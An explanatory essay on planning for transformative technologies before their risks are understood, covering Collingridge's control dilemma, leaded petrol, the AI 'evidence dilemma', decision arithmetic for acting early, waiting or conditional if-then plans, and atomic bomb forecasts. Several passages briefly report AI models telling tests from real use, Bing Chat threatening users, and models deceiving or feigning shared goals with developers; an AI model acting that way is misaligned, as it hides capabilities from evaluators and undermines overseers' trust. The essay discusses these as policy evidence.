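# Planning for transformative technologies before their risks are understood

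## Why new technologies are hard to control in time

Technology governance means steering a technology through laws, public spending, technical standards or treaties. It is hardest when the technology is new and its effects are uncertain. The stakes are highest with a transformative technology, one that changes how societies live or how power is distributed among them, rather than just one industry or weapon. The car and nuclear fission are familiar examples, and many researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. A government can intervene early, when it knows little, or late, when much already depends on the technology. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) about this dilemma, and later studies keep returning to his version of it.

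### The dilemma of control

Collingridge held that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and can still change it to prevent them. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are clear, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". He called the failure of early forecasting the "prediction horn" of this dilemma and the failure of late reaction the "control horn".

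A technology becomes harder to change over time because of what he called entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around it, so changing it means changing many things at once. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how political support for a technology also grows as it spreads, among firms and users with an interest in it. These defenders organise before opponents do because the technology's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and fall on everyone.

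Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the effects on social life. Decades later these effects were well known, but changing the car had become very hard.

### Lead in petrol

The lead in petrol fits the dilemma less neatly than the car as a whole. Researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, first tried a lead compound in petrol in 1921 to stop engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that reduces an engine's power. According to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, other anti-knock additives already existed, but the company's researchers believed that lead would earn more money.

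Scientists immediately urged the American government to investigate the risk leaded petrol posed to public health, as the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* recounts. Two deaths had closed the first production line, and workers making the additive hallucinated insects. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told a conference in the mid-1920s that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes his prediction that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that people would be slow to notice the poisoning.

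Petrol companies sold leaded petrol anyway. By 1968 about a fifth of all the lead consumed in the United States went into petrol, according to figures in McEvoy (1979), *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised. Meanwhile, Robert Kehoe's research dominated the science. He had studied workers in the lead industry and concluded that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes his findings as the source of a mistaken safety limit. Kehoe also tested rural Mexicans who lived far from any industrial source of lead, and found levels of up to 15 micrograms. British city dwellers had 10 to 25, which he took to be close enough to the natural level to be safe. His critic Patterson argued that the natural level ought to be about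 0.2, in which case the city dwellers had 50 to 125 times the natural level.

In October 1979, McEvoy thought the evidence that everyday exposure to lead caused harm was barely circumstantial, and doubted that conclusive proof would ever come. Removing the lead would waste a great deal of Britain's money if it turned out to be harmless, but waiting for proof might allow irreversible damage to children's development if the fears were right. He could estimate what each measure would cost but not what it was worth, so he couldn't do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Instead, he compared measures by their cost per microgram of reduction in people's blood lead. A government could then pay for a cheap measure as insurance, or decide that the premium was too high and spend the money elsewhere.

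Stronger evidence began to appear that same year. The American researcher Herbert Needleman had collected the milk teeth of thousands of children. Sutton, writing in *Chemistry World*, reports that teeth from children on streets with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as teeth from children in leafy suburbs. The more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests. This was a correlation, and the lead industry's trade association asked Congress to abandon or delay its planned legislation. By then, lead was also a problem for cars. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that it disabled the catalytic converter, which burns up carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust, but fuel companies still fought hard to keep lead in petrol.

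This history supports Collingridge's claim that technologies are hard to control once they are established. It gives much less support to his claim that their harms are hard to predict early on. In the 1920s governments had a specific, reasoned warning from a competent scientist, and the industry had other additives available, but governments lacked proof of the danger. Collingridge's summary does not distinguish between being unable to prove a danger and being unable to foresee it.

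### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this problem. In a decision under risk, people can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each. Early choices about a technology are decisions under ignorance, because the list itself is incomplete. He proposed making these decisions "corrigible", or easy to correct. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it takes little time or money.

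In practice this means keeping several technical options available, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and distrusting projects that spend heavily on specialised infrastructure before anyone can learn from them. It also means watching for self-fulfilling forecasts. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's example from energy policy. Planners assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in consumption seems to confirm the forecast. For petrol in the 1920s, Collingridge would presumably have advised keeping the rival additives in use and funding research on lead that did not depend on a single expert.

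Keeping a technology correctable costs money, as Collingridge admitted, because small units give up economies of scale and monitoring must be funded. Croy objects that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to take the most correctable path gives no guidance on which path that is or how much to pay for it. Some mistakes are too trivial to insure against, and when time is short, as in the race to the moon, a less flexible course may be sensible. Croy concludes that correctability is worth having but that choosing it well takes at least some ability to predict. Most technologies allow some prediction, in Croy's view, and the electric car in 1990 was far better understood than the petrol car in 1908.

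The record since 1980 supports Croy's view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many environmental and safety risks well, especially where a new product causes harm through a familiar mechanism. When lead was used in a new additive, for example, physicians had known for centuries that the metal was poisonous. Civil aviation and nuclear power did well because a small number of competent operators could build layers of precaution into equipment and training. The article expects more trouble where the mechanism of harm is itself new, where the risk depends on how people and governments respond, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities. It also cautions that regulators usually lagged behind before catching up, which works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

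### Significance, plans and time

Recognising a technology's strategic significance means judging how much it will alter the balance of power or the safety of societies. Operational planning means settling in advance who will do what, with which means and in which circumstances. A government can do either without the other, so it may know that a technology matters and still not be ready for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that the countries that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The declaration recognised the significance of those risks but did not settle which office in which country would act if one of them appeared. Conversely, a government can plan the evacuation of towns around a nuclear reactor by setting zones, arranging buses and giving an official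 the power to order it, without forming a view on how nuclear energy will change the world.

An early warning is a reasoned claim, made before the harm or the capability exists, that a technology will bring a specific danger. Henderson's prediction was an early warning, but general unease about progress is not. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that turns out to be minor or nonexistent. A missed warning is a real danger that nobody foresaw, or that somebody foresaw but nobody acted on in time, as happened with leaded petrol. False alarms and missed warnings are easy to tell apart afterwards, but in 1979 McEvoy could not tell which he was looking at.

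Whether a warning is useful depends on two lengths of time. Lead time runs from a clear sign of danger to the point after which it is too late to act. Preparation time is how long it takes to build an adequate response once the decision is made. If a clear sign would give two years' notice and the response takes five years to build, work has to start three years before the sign appears. More generally, if preparation time P is longer than lead time L, work must begin at least P − L before the clear sign, while the evidence is still unclear. If P is shorter than L, a government can wait for the clear sign before it starts.

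That inequality is the main argument for planning before the risks are understood, and its weakness is that nobody knows L in advance. Forecasters estimate L from a reference class, the set of past cases they consider comparable, and choosing different cases can give a very different answer. One way to handle this uncertainty is a conditional plan, which people prepare now and carry out only if a sign agreed in advance appears. This allows some preparation before the sign appears without committing anyone to the whole response.

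### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Policymakers face a version of this problem with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts that followed the Bletchley meeting, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities advance suddenly.

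AI advanced further before the review was even published. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the review came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, Bengio among them, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

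*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeated the 2025 wording of the dilemma. The 2026 edition of the international review kept the dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues now warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. Collingridge's argument was about technology becoming entrenched. The new warning suggests that his remedy should also cover regulation, so rules that governments make before they understand the risks ought to be easy to repeal.

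In both dilemmas, acting early means acting with little knowledge and waiting brings trouble, but the kind of trouble differs. For Collingridge, people learn about a technology by using it, and by then it is hard to change. General-purpose AI keeps changing while researchers gather evidence, so findings about one generation of systems may have little bearing on the next. Testing before release does not fully solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

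The consequences of acting late also differ. Collingridge thought late control was expensive and slow, but according to the AI reviews it may be impossible. Open-weight models are the clearest case. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies after that, so a decision to publish is almost impossible to correct.

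*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes addressing some risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) now and deferring others until more is known about the relevant capabilities. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The paper accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. Its plan relies on the expectation that safety research will speed up enough to leave time to respond to the deferred risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against using thin evidence as a reason to postpone transparency rules, since such rules are one of the ways a government gets evidence.

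The 2025 review describes early warning systems as a partial remedy. These systems trigger safeguards chosen in advance when new evidence of risk appears. They usually rely on a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which an AI system's developer or a government has said the system needs stronger safeguards. They work only if the warning comes early enough and somebody has prepared the response.

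### From forecast to revision

Five steps lead from the first idea of a transformative technology to a working response. A forecast estimates what the technology will be able to do and roughly when. A warning identifies a specific danger in that forecast and has to reach someone with the power to act, as physicists' warnings about an atomic bomb eventually did. A decision commits money and authority, usually before there is proof. A plan sets out the tasks, people and equipment needed to carry out the decision. Revision changes or drops the plan as evidence arrives, which is possible only if the earlier decisions allowed for it.

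## Whether to act now, wait or prepare a conditional plan

A government that suspects a new technology is dangerous can build a full response now, wait for a clear sign of danger, or prepare a conditional plan. People who disagree about which is best often want the same outcome but disagree about the values of a few quantities. Simple arithmetic shows how much each one matters.

### The choice in numbers

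Let p be the chance that the technology proves dangerous, L the loss if it does and nobody is ready, c the cost of full preparation, and q the chance that lead time is shorter than preparation time. (From here on, L means the loss, not lead time.) A government that prepares now pays c whatever happens. One that waits pays nothing if the technology is harmless. If the technology is dangerous, a government that waited runs out of time and suffers L with probability q, and otherwise pays c later. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p[qL + (1−q)c].

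Suppose p is 0.1, q is 0.5, L is 100 and c is 3, with L and c in the same unit of money. Preparing now costs 3. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 3), or 5.15. A conditional plan might be to draft the legal powers, train a few people and agree on the sign, so that the full response is faster once the sign appears. If that costs 0.5 and cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1, the total expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 3), or 1.77.

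These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real technology, but they help find where the best choice changes. With everything else held fixed, waiting is better than full preparation only if p is below about 6% or q is below about 28%. The conditional plan is better than waiting once p passes 1.3%, and worse than full preparation once p passes 20%. The plan is therefore the best choice for someone who thinks there is a one in fifty chance of danger, while full preparation is best for someone who thinks the chance is one in three.

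False alarms make the conditional plan more expensive. Let f be the chance that the agreed sign appears if the technology is harmless, in which case the government pays for a full response it didn't need. This adds (1−p)fc, or 2.7f, to the plan's cost. The total reaches 3 when f is about 46%, and above that preparing now is cheaper. The conditional plan can therefore be the cheaper of the two even when most alarms are false. At 46%, about four in five would be, because harmless cases are so much more common than dangerous ones. Even with f at 10%, nearly half the alarms would be false, so officials could easily lose faith in a plan that was still well worth having. Waiting doesn't avoid this cost, since a government that waits for a sign can also react to a misleading one.

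All of this assumes that preparation works fully. If it prevents only half the loss, preparing now costs 8, waiting costs 7.65 and the conditional plan costs 6.27. Preparing now beats waiting only if preparation prevents at least 57% of the loss. Early preparation may also be less effective than late preparation because the people designing it know less, as Collingridge worried. If a response built now would prevent 60% of the loss and one built after a clear sign would prevent 90%, preparing now costs 7, waiting costs 5.65 and the conditional plan costs 2.67. Anyone who wants to act early therefore has to show both that the danger is real and that something useful can be done early.

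### What irreversibility changes

The arithmetic so far leaves out what people might learn later and whether they will be free to act on it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate article by Claude Henry the same year both addressed this problem. Analysts often replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and then picked the option with the highest total, which undervalues any option that leaves the choice open.

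Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result with two periods. A government can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and the government learns the true benefits of each use at the start of the second period. As an invented example, suppose a dam would be worth 10 in the second period and the untouched valley either 0 or 16, with equal chances. The valley is worth 8 on average, which is less than the dam. But a government that waits can build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 0 and keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 16, for an average of 13. The extra 3 over the dam's 10 is the option value, so building the dam at once makes sense only if it earns at least 3 more than the valley in the first period.

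In Fisher's notation, θ stands for what is still unknown, B₂(1,θ) for the second-period benefit if the land is developed, and B₂(0,θ) for the benefit if it is preserved. The option value is E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}, where E is the average over the possible values of θ. It is never negative, because choosing after learning is on average at least as good as choosing before. The result holds even if no one dislikes risk, provided that people learn something by waiting and can act on it.

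This is an argument for holding back on a dangerous technology. If a mistake would be permanent, going ahead destroys the option to stop. But the same mathematics applies to the costs of control. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found that waiting also has value for a firm deciding whether to build a factory when it cannot recover the money and does not know the future price of its product. Fisher shows that their formula is equivalent to the environmental one. The OECD gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, which have only one use. Much of what a government does to control a technology is also hard to reverse. If it closes an industry or builds specialised laboratories and the danger turns out to be minor, it cannot get most of the money back.

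There is therefore more reason to delay whichever step is harder to undo. In the model above, the government cannot recover any of c, and nine times out of ten the spending brings no benefit. If it could recover half of c whenever the technology proved harmless, preparing now would cost 1.65, slightly less than the conditional plan. Rules that expire and staff who can move to other work make early action cheaper in the same way.

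Economists have been cautious about turning option value into a general rule of precaution. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, call the economic basis for such a rule weak because other effects interfere. For instance, people who face a more uncertain future may want to set aside more wealth for it, which can mean consuming less now or investing more. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if people's attitude to risk meets a particular condition. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, also point out that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and that precaution can serve as cover for protectionism.

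### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Governments and firms usually have more options than using a technology or banning it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. The damage is then proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

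A sector should switch to the new technology when its gain in output today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the probability that a disaster happens now, times the probability that the sector can't switch back, times the value it would then lose. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will. More sectors should then adopt the technology, slowly at first and faster later, starting with the least dangerous.

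In the paper's worked example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. Damage runs from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

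Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology more damaging if it goes wrong, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. This result holds only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces; otherwise, faster growth favours faster adoption.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is very harmful to society can be very profitable. A tax that varied by sector would correct both problems, but a government would need to know a great deal to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder alternative, in which low-risk sectors choose freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date.

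These results depend heavily on how people learn. In the model, 20 quiet years lower the estimated chance of harm from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster typically took 60 years to appear instead of 20, the same quiet period would lower it only to about 15%. The model also assumes that people learn equally fast however widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people learn through use, and the conclusion generally reverses. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside real markets. If so, faster adoption brings the benefits and reveals the problems sooner. Gans finds the case for faster adoption stronger when adoption is reversible, so it is weakest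 for the irreversible harms that worry Acemoglu and Lensman most.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which a regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This lets people learn from use while withdrawal is still possible, provided the harm would show up in a limited trial.

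### The case for acting early

The best-known argument against waiting for a clear sign of danger from AI is that no such sign will come. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, claims that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to many of the scientists involved. He also thinks people misunderstand fire alarms. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing bell, but the bell "tells us that it's socially okay to react to the fire" (quoted in *What's a fire alarm for?*). In a psychology experiment he cites, three quarters of the students who sat alone in a room filling with smoke did something about it, but far fewer did when the people around them stayed calm.

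He thinks AGI has no equivalent of the bell, so experts will go on waiting for one another to react. In the model, if nobody will ever accept a sign as clear enough, q is 1 and waiting costs 10. A conditional plan is also useless because nothing will trigger it. Full preparation costs 3, so it is by far the best choice as long as there is something useful to prepare.

People have moved past many proposed signs without much alarm. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, mentions chess, Go and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Some people once saw each as a sign that AGI was close, but none was ever widely accepted as one. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected to Yudkowsky's history on the grounds that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Experts have evidently been wrong in both directions.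 That is a good reason to be unsure of q, but it doesn't show that q is close to 1.

*Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, questioned the psychology behind Yudkowsky's argument. Grace argued that people do respond to large risks as evidence builds up, without a single event making it respectable to do so. Embarrassment is an obstacle, but a group can get over it in other ways, for example when a few respected members say openly that they are worried. Her reply matters for conditional plans because such a plan requires a small number of officials or managers to agree in advance on what they will count as an alarm. That is difficult, but much less demanding than the alarm Yudkowsky had in mind, which the whole world would have to recognise.

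Another argument for acting early, made in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is that the available evidence is biased towards making AI look safe. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory. And a run of successes can mislead people, as it did the engineers of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. A government that infers a low p from the lack of recorded harm may be making the same mistake.

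They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers go about it. Banning a food ingredient is the first kind of rule, and requiring a nutrition label is the second. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone bans, but think it is a reason to hurry with requirements such as registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Without such requirements, companies have an incentive not to write problems down. The paper quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later be used against the company in court. By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the paper's 15 proposed measures of this kind, and Britain and the United States one each.

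Their opponents want a higher standard of proof. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked for policy based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to know first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The two sides disagree less about bans than it sounds. The remaining dispute is about the drawbacks of reporting rules. Critics worry that the information could lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and his co-authors answer that if it does, the information will have persuaded policymakers, as evidence should.

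In the model, these reporting rules cost far less than c and reduce q by making signs of danger visible earlier, so they look more like part of a conditional plan than full preparation. Yudkowsky argues for spending much more, and the case for reporting rules doesn't justify that.

### The case for waiting and building resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument against trying to anticipate every danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that most feared dangers never materialise, and that the dangers that do arise are often not the ones people feared. Money spent guarding against hypothetical harms is therefore mostly wasted, and it leaves less for coping with surprises. In his view, societies become safer mainly by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it, and by having the wealth and knowledge to recover. He called this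 capacity resilience. His position resembles Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions, but Wildavsky worried much more about the harm from holding technologies back.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject the model's starting point because estimates of p for an AI catastrophe are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game, but there is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model for an AI catastrophe. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

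*AI as Normal Technology* also disputes the value of q. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", because organisations take a long time to change how they work. If that is right, governments will usually have time to respond, so q would be low. With q at 0.1, waiting costs 1.27 in the model, less than half as much as preparing now.

They also think c is much higher than advocates of control assume. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would mean fewer people able to do safety research on it, and many applications relying on the same model, so that one flaw could affect all of them. Attackers could ignore the restrictions while defenders obeyed them. Control would then raise L as well as c. They prefer defences at the point where harm would occur. To stop phishing, for example, they would improve email filters and browser security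 instead of trying to build a model that can't write a deceptive email, because the model has no information about whether a persuasive message is for marketing or fraud.

Resilience can be added to the model as a reduction in L. Suppose that spending 1 on stronger defences cuts the loss from 100 to 60. Waiting then costs 4.15 instead of 5.15, but adding the same defences to the conditional plan raises its cost from 1.77 to 2.37, because the plan already makes an unprepared loss unlikely. This comparison understates the value of resilience because the model contains a single danger, whereas better hospitals or more secure software help against many, including some that nobody has thought of. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later article by Narayanan and Kapoor, bases its case for adaptability on this point and warns against "the false comfort of prediction".

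However, a government that chooses to wait is acting as if p or q were low, even if it never estimates them. It doesn't need a precise estimate. In the example above, it only needs to know whether p is above or below 1.3% to decide if a conditional plan is worth paying for. Resilience also works best when damage is limited and people can recover from it, because Wildavsky's trial and error requires that people survive an error to learn from it.

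The claim about speed can also be challenged. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035, but she argues that the important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would also give little protection if a small group could do great harm with a capability as soon as it existed. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly answer that society can defend against such groups at other points, for instance by screening orders for dangerous biological materials.

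Their proposals include more preparation than the word "wait" suggests. They recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, which they expect to help however AI develops. Casper and his co-authors want several of the same things. The two groups disagree mainly about restrictions on who may build or use powerful AI.

### The case for conditional plans

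*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes promises by AI developers that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, they will delay releasing or even developing it until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests a chance of more than 10% for someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model would have to ensure that determined users could not get this advice from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights. If the developer couldn't do both, it should not release the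 model or even store it.

Such a promise is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal test, researchers would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers could set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism. They could also have a human expert advise novices over a chat service, as a future AI might, and use the transcripts to build quicker tests. The least expensive option is to ask the model questions about biology. A model that does badly on these easier tasks probably couldn't help a novice make a weapon, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could.

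Because tests can miss things, Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that protections are required when an AI model gets close to the tripwire. In the decision model, a buffer reduces q but increases f. With the numbers used so far, cutting q from 10% to 5% saves 0.485, which is worth an increase of up to 18 percentage points in the rate of false alarms. A wide buffer can be worthwhile when the loss would be very large compared with the cost of responding.

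The promise is politically attractive because people can support it without agreeing on p. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the promise to produce real protections soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive will expect little beyond some testing. The promise also gives a company a reason to start work on protections early enough to have them ready. In a companion article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for putting imperfect measures into practice quickly and improving them, much as companies do with their products.

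Karnofsky acknowledges several weaknesses in this approach. Companies are unlikely to let voluntary promises stop them from pursuing large commercial opportunities, so he thinks regulation, and probably international coordination, will eventually be necessary. Tests can never fully rule out a dangerous capability. The approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Early promises may also let a developer stop complying if a less careful competitor is close to overtaking it. This exception may be reasonable for a single company, but it would apply in the kind of race where the promise matters most.

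Critics doubt that anyone will keep these promises. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed signs of deception or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. Nobody had made that promise, but the example shows how easily people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. A critic of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, which proposes an international treaty along these lines, asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

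The model's figure of 1.77 for the conditional plan assumes that everyone does what they promised once the sign appears. If they do so only half the time, and otherwise suffer the full loss, the figure rises to about 6.1, twice that for preparing now. The conditional plan is better than preparing now only if people follow through more than about 86% of the time. It therefore needs money, legal authority and a named person in charge before the sign appears, because these are hardest to arrange when there is strong pressure to carry on.

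Robust decision making is a more general way to compare plans when people can't agree on probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND, an American research institute, and set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst uses a computer to test each plan against many possible futures, and looks for plans that do reasonably well in most of them rather than the best plan for one forecast. The analyst also works out which conditions would make each plan fail, so that planners can change the plan or watch for those conditions.

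We can do a very small version of this with the model. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for three values of p. The other numbers are the same as before, and there are no false alarms or broken promises.

| Chance of danger (p) | Prepare now | Wait | Conditional plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.00 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 5.15 | 1.77 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 15.45 | 4.31 |

The conditional plan is the cheapest choice in only one row, but at worst it costs 1.3 more than the best alternative, compared with 2.5 more for preparing now and 12.4 more for waiting. Someone who doesn't know which row is correct therefore has a good reason to choose the conditional plan without first settling the argument about p. Winter and Bullock similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that government capacity is worth building now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

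One weakness of the method is that analysts still choose which futures to include. Waiting would look best if the table stopped at 1%, and preparing now would look best if it included only values above 20%. The table also cannot include a danger that nobody has imagined, and Wildavsky's argument for general resilience is strongest for such dangers. The method can, however, identify where a plan is fragile. The conditional plan is most fragile in the reliability of the sign and people's willingness to act on it, so these most need testing before anyone relies on them.

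## How well people have foreseen technologies and their effects

A conditional plan requires some forecast of what the technology might do. The forecast may concern whether the technology is possible, when it will arrive or what it will change. People often confuse these questions, but someone who is right about one can be badly wrong about another. In *The future is not what it used to be*, John Kay (1998) looked back at predictions from the 1960s and gave the example of automated grocery stores. Kay wrote that they were technically feasible by 1998, but people did not want them.

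People have been best at predicting which technologies would be possible and much worse at predicting when they would arrive. They have probably been even worse at predicting how technologies would affect society, but hardly anyone has measured this.

### Moonshine and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and, by his own later account, thought of a way it might be done that same month. If a neutron hitting an atom released two more neutrons, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would keep growing. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts that Szilárd quickly saw that this might make a bomb possible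 as well as a source of power, partly because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*.

Rutherford had reasons for his view. The experiments he knew of used far more energy than they released, and Szilárd could not name an element that would behave as his idea required. Szilárd looked for one in the laboratory without success. Enrico Fermi's team began splitting uranium atoms in 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that year, but she had no proof and her suggestion had little influence. Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. Within about a week of the news becoming public, three physicists had independently worked out that a chain reaction was possible.

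A well-informed person in 1934 could therefore have argued that an atomic bomb was conceivable, but had no sound way to predict when one would be built, because that depended on a discovery that people had already missed once and might have kept missing.

### The estimates for the atomic bomb

After 1938 the main doubt was whether anyone could afford to build a bomb. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only 0.7% of it is the uranium-235 that the simplest bomb needs. The two are chemically identical, so separating them takes enormous effort. A bomb needs at least a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The cost of a bomb was roughly the amount of uranium-235 it needed multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. Physicists in 1939 knew neither number, and errors in the two estimates would multiply.

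In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate that the critical mass of uranium was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer that reflected escaping neutrons back in. No aircraft of the time could have carried such a bomb. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, arrived at "something like a pound or two", between 50,000 and 100,000 times less than 44 tons. Ord gives both as figures for uranium-235, but also credits Frisch and Peierls with being the first to consider fast neutrons in fairly pure uranium-235. Perrin was therefore probably calculating for a different reaction, and the gap may come mostly from that difference rather than from bad arithmetic.

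Frisch and Peierls's work led Britain to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941, four years before the first bombs. The table compares the committee's figures with what happened, using Ord's numbers for Little Boy, the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima.

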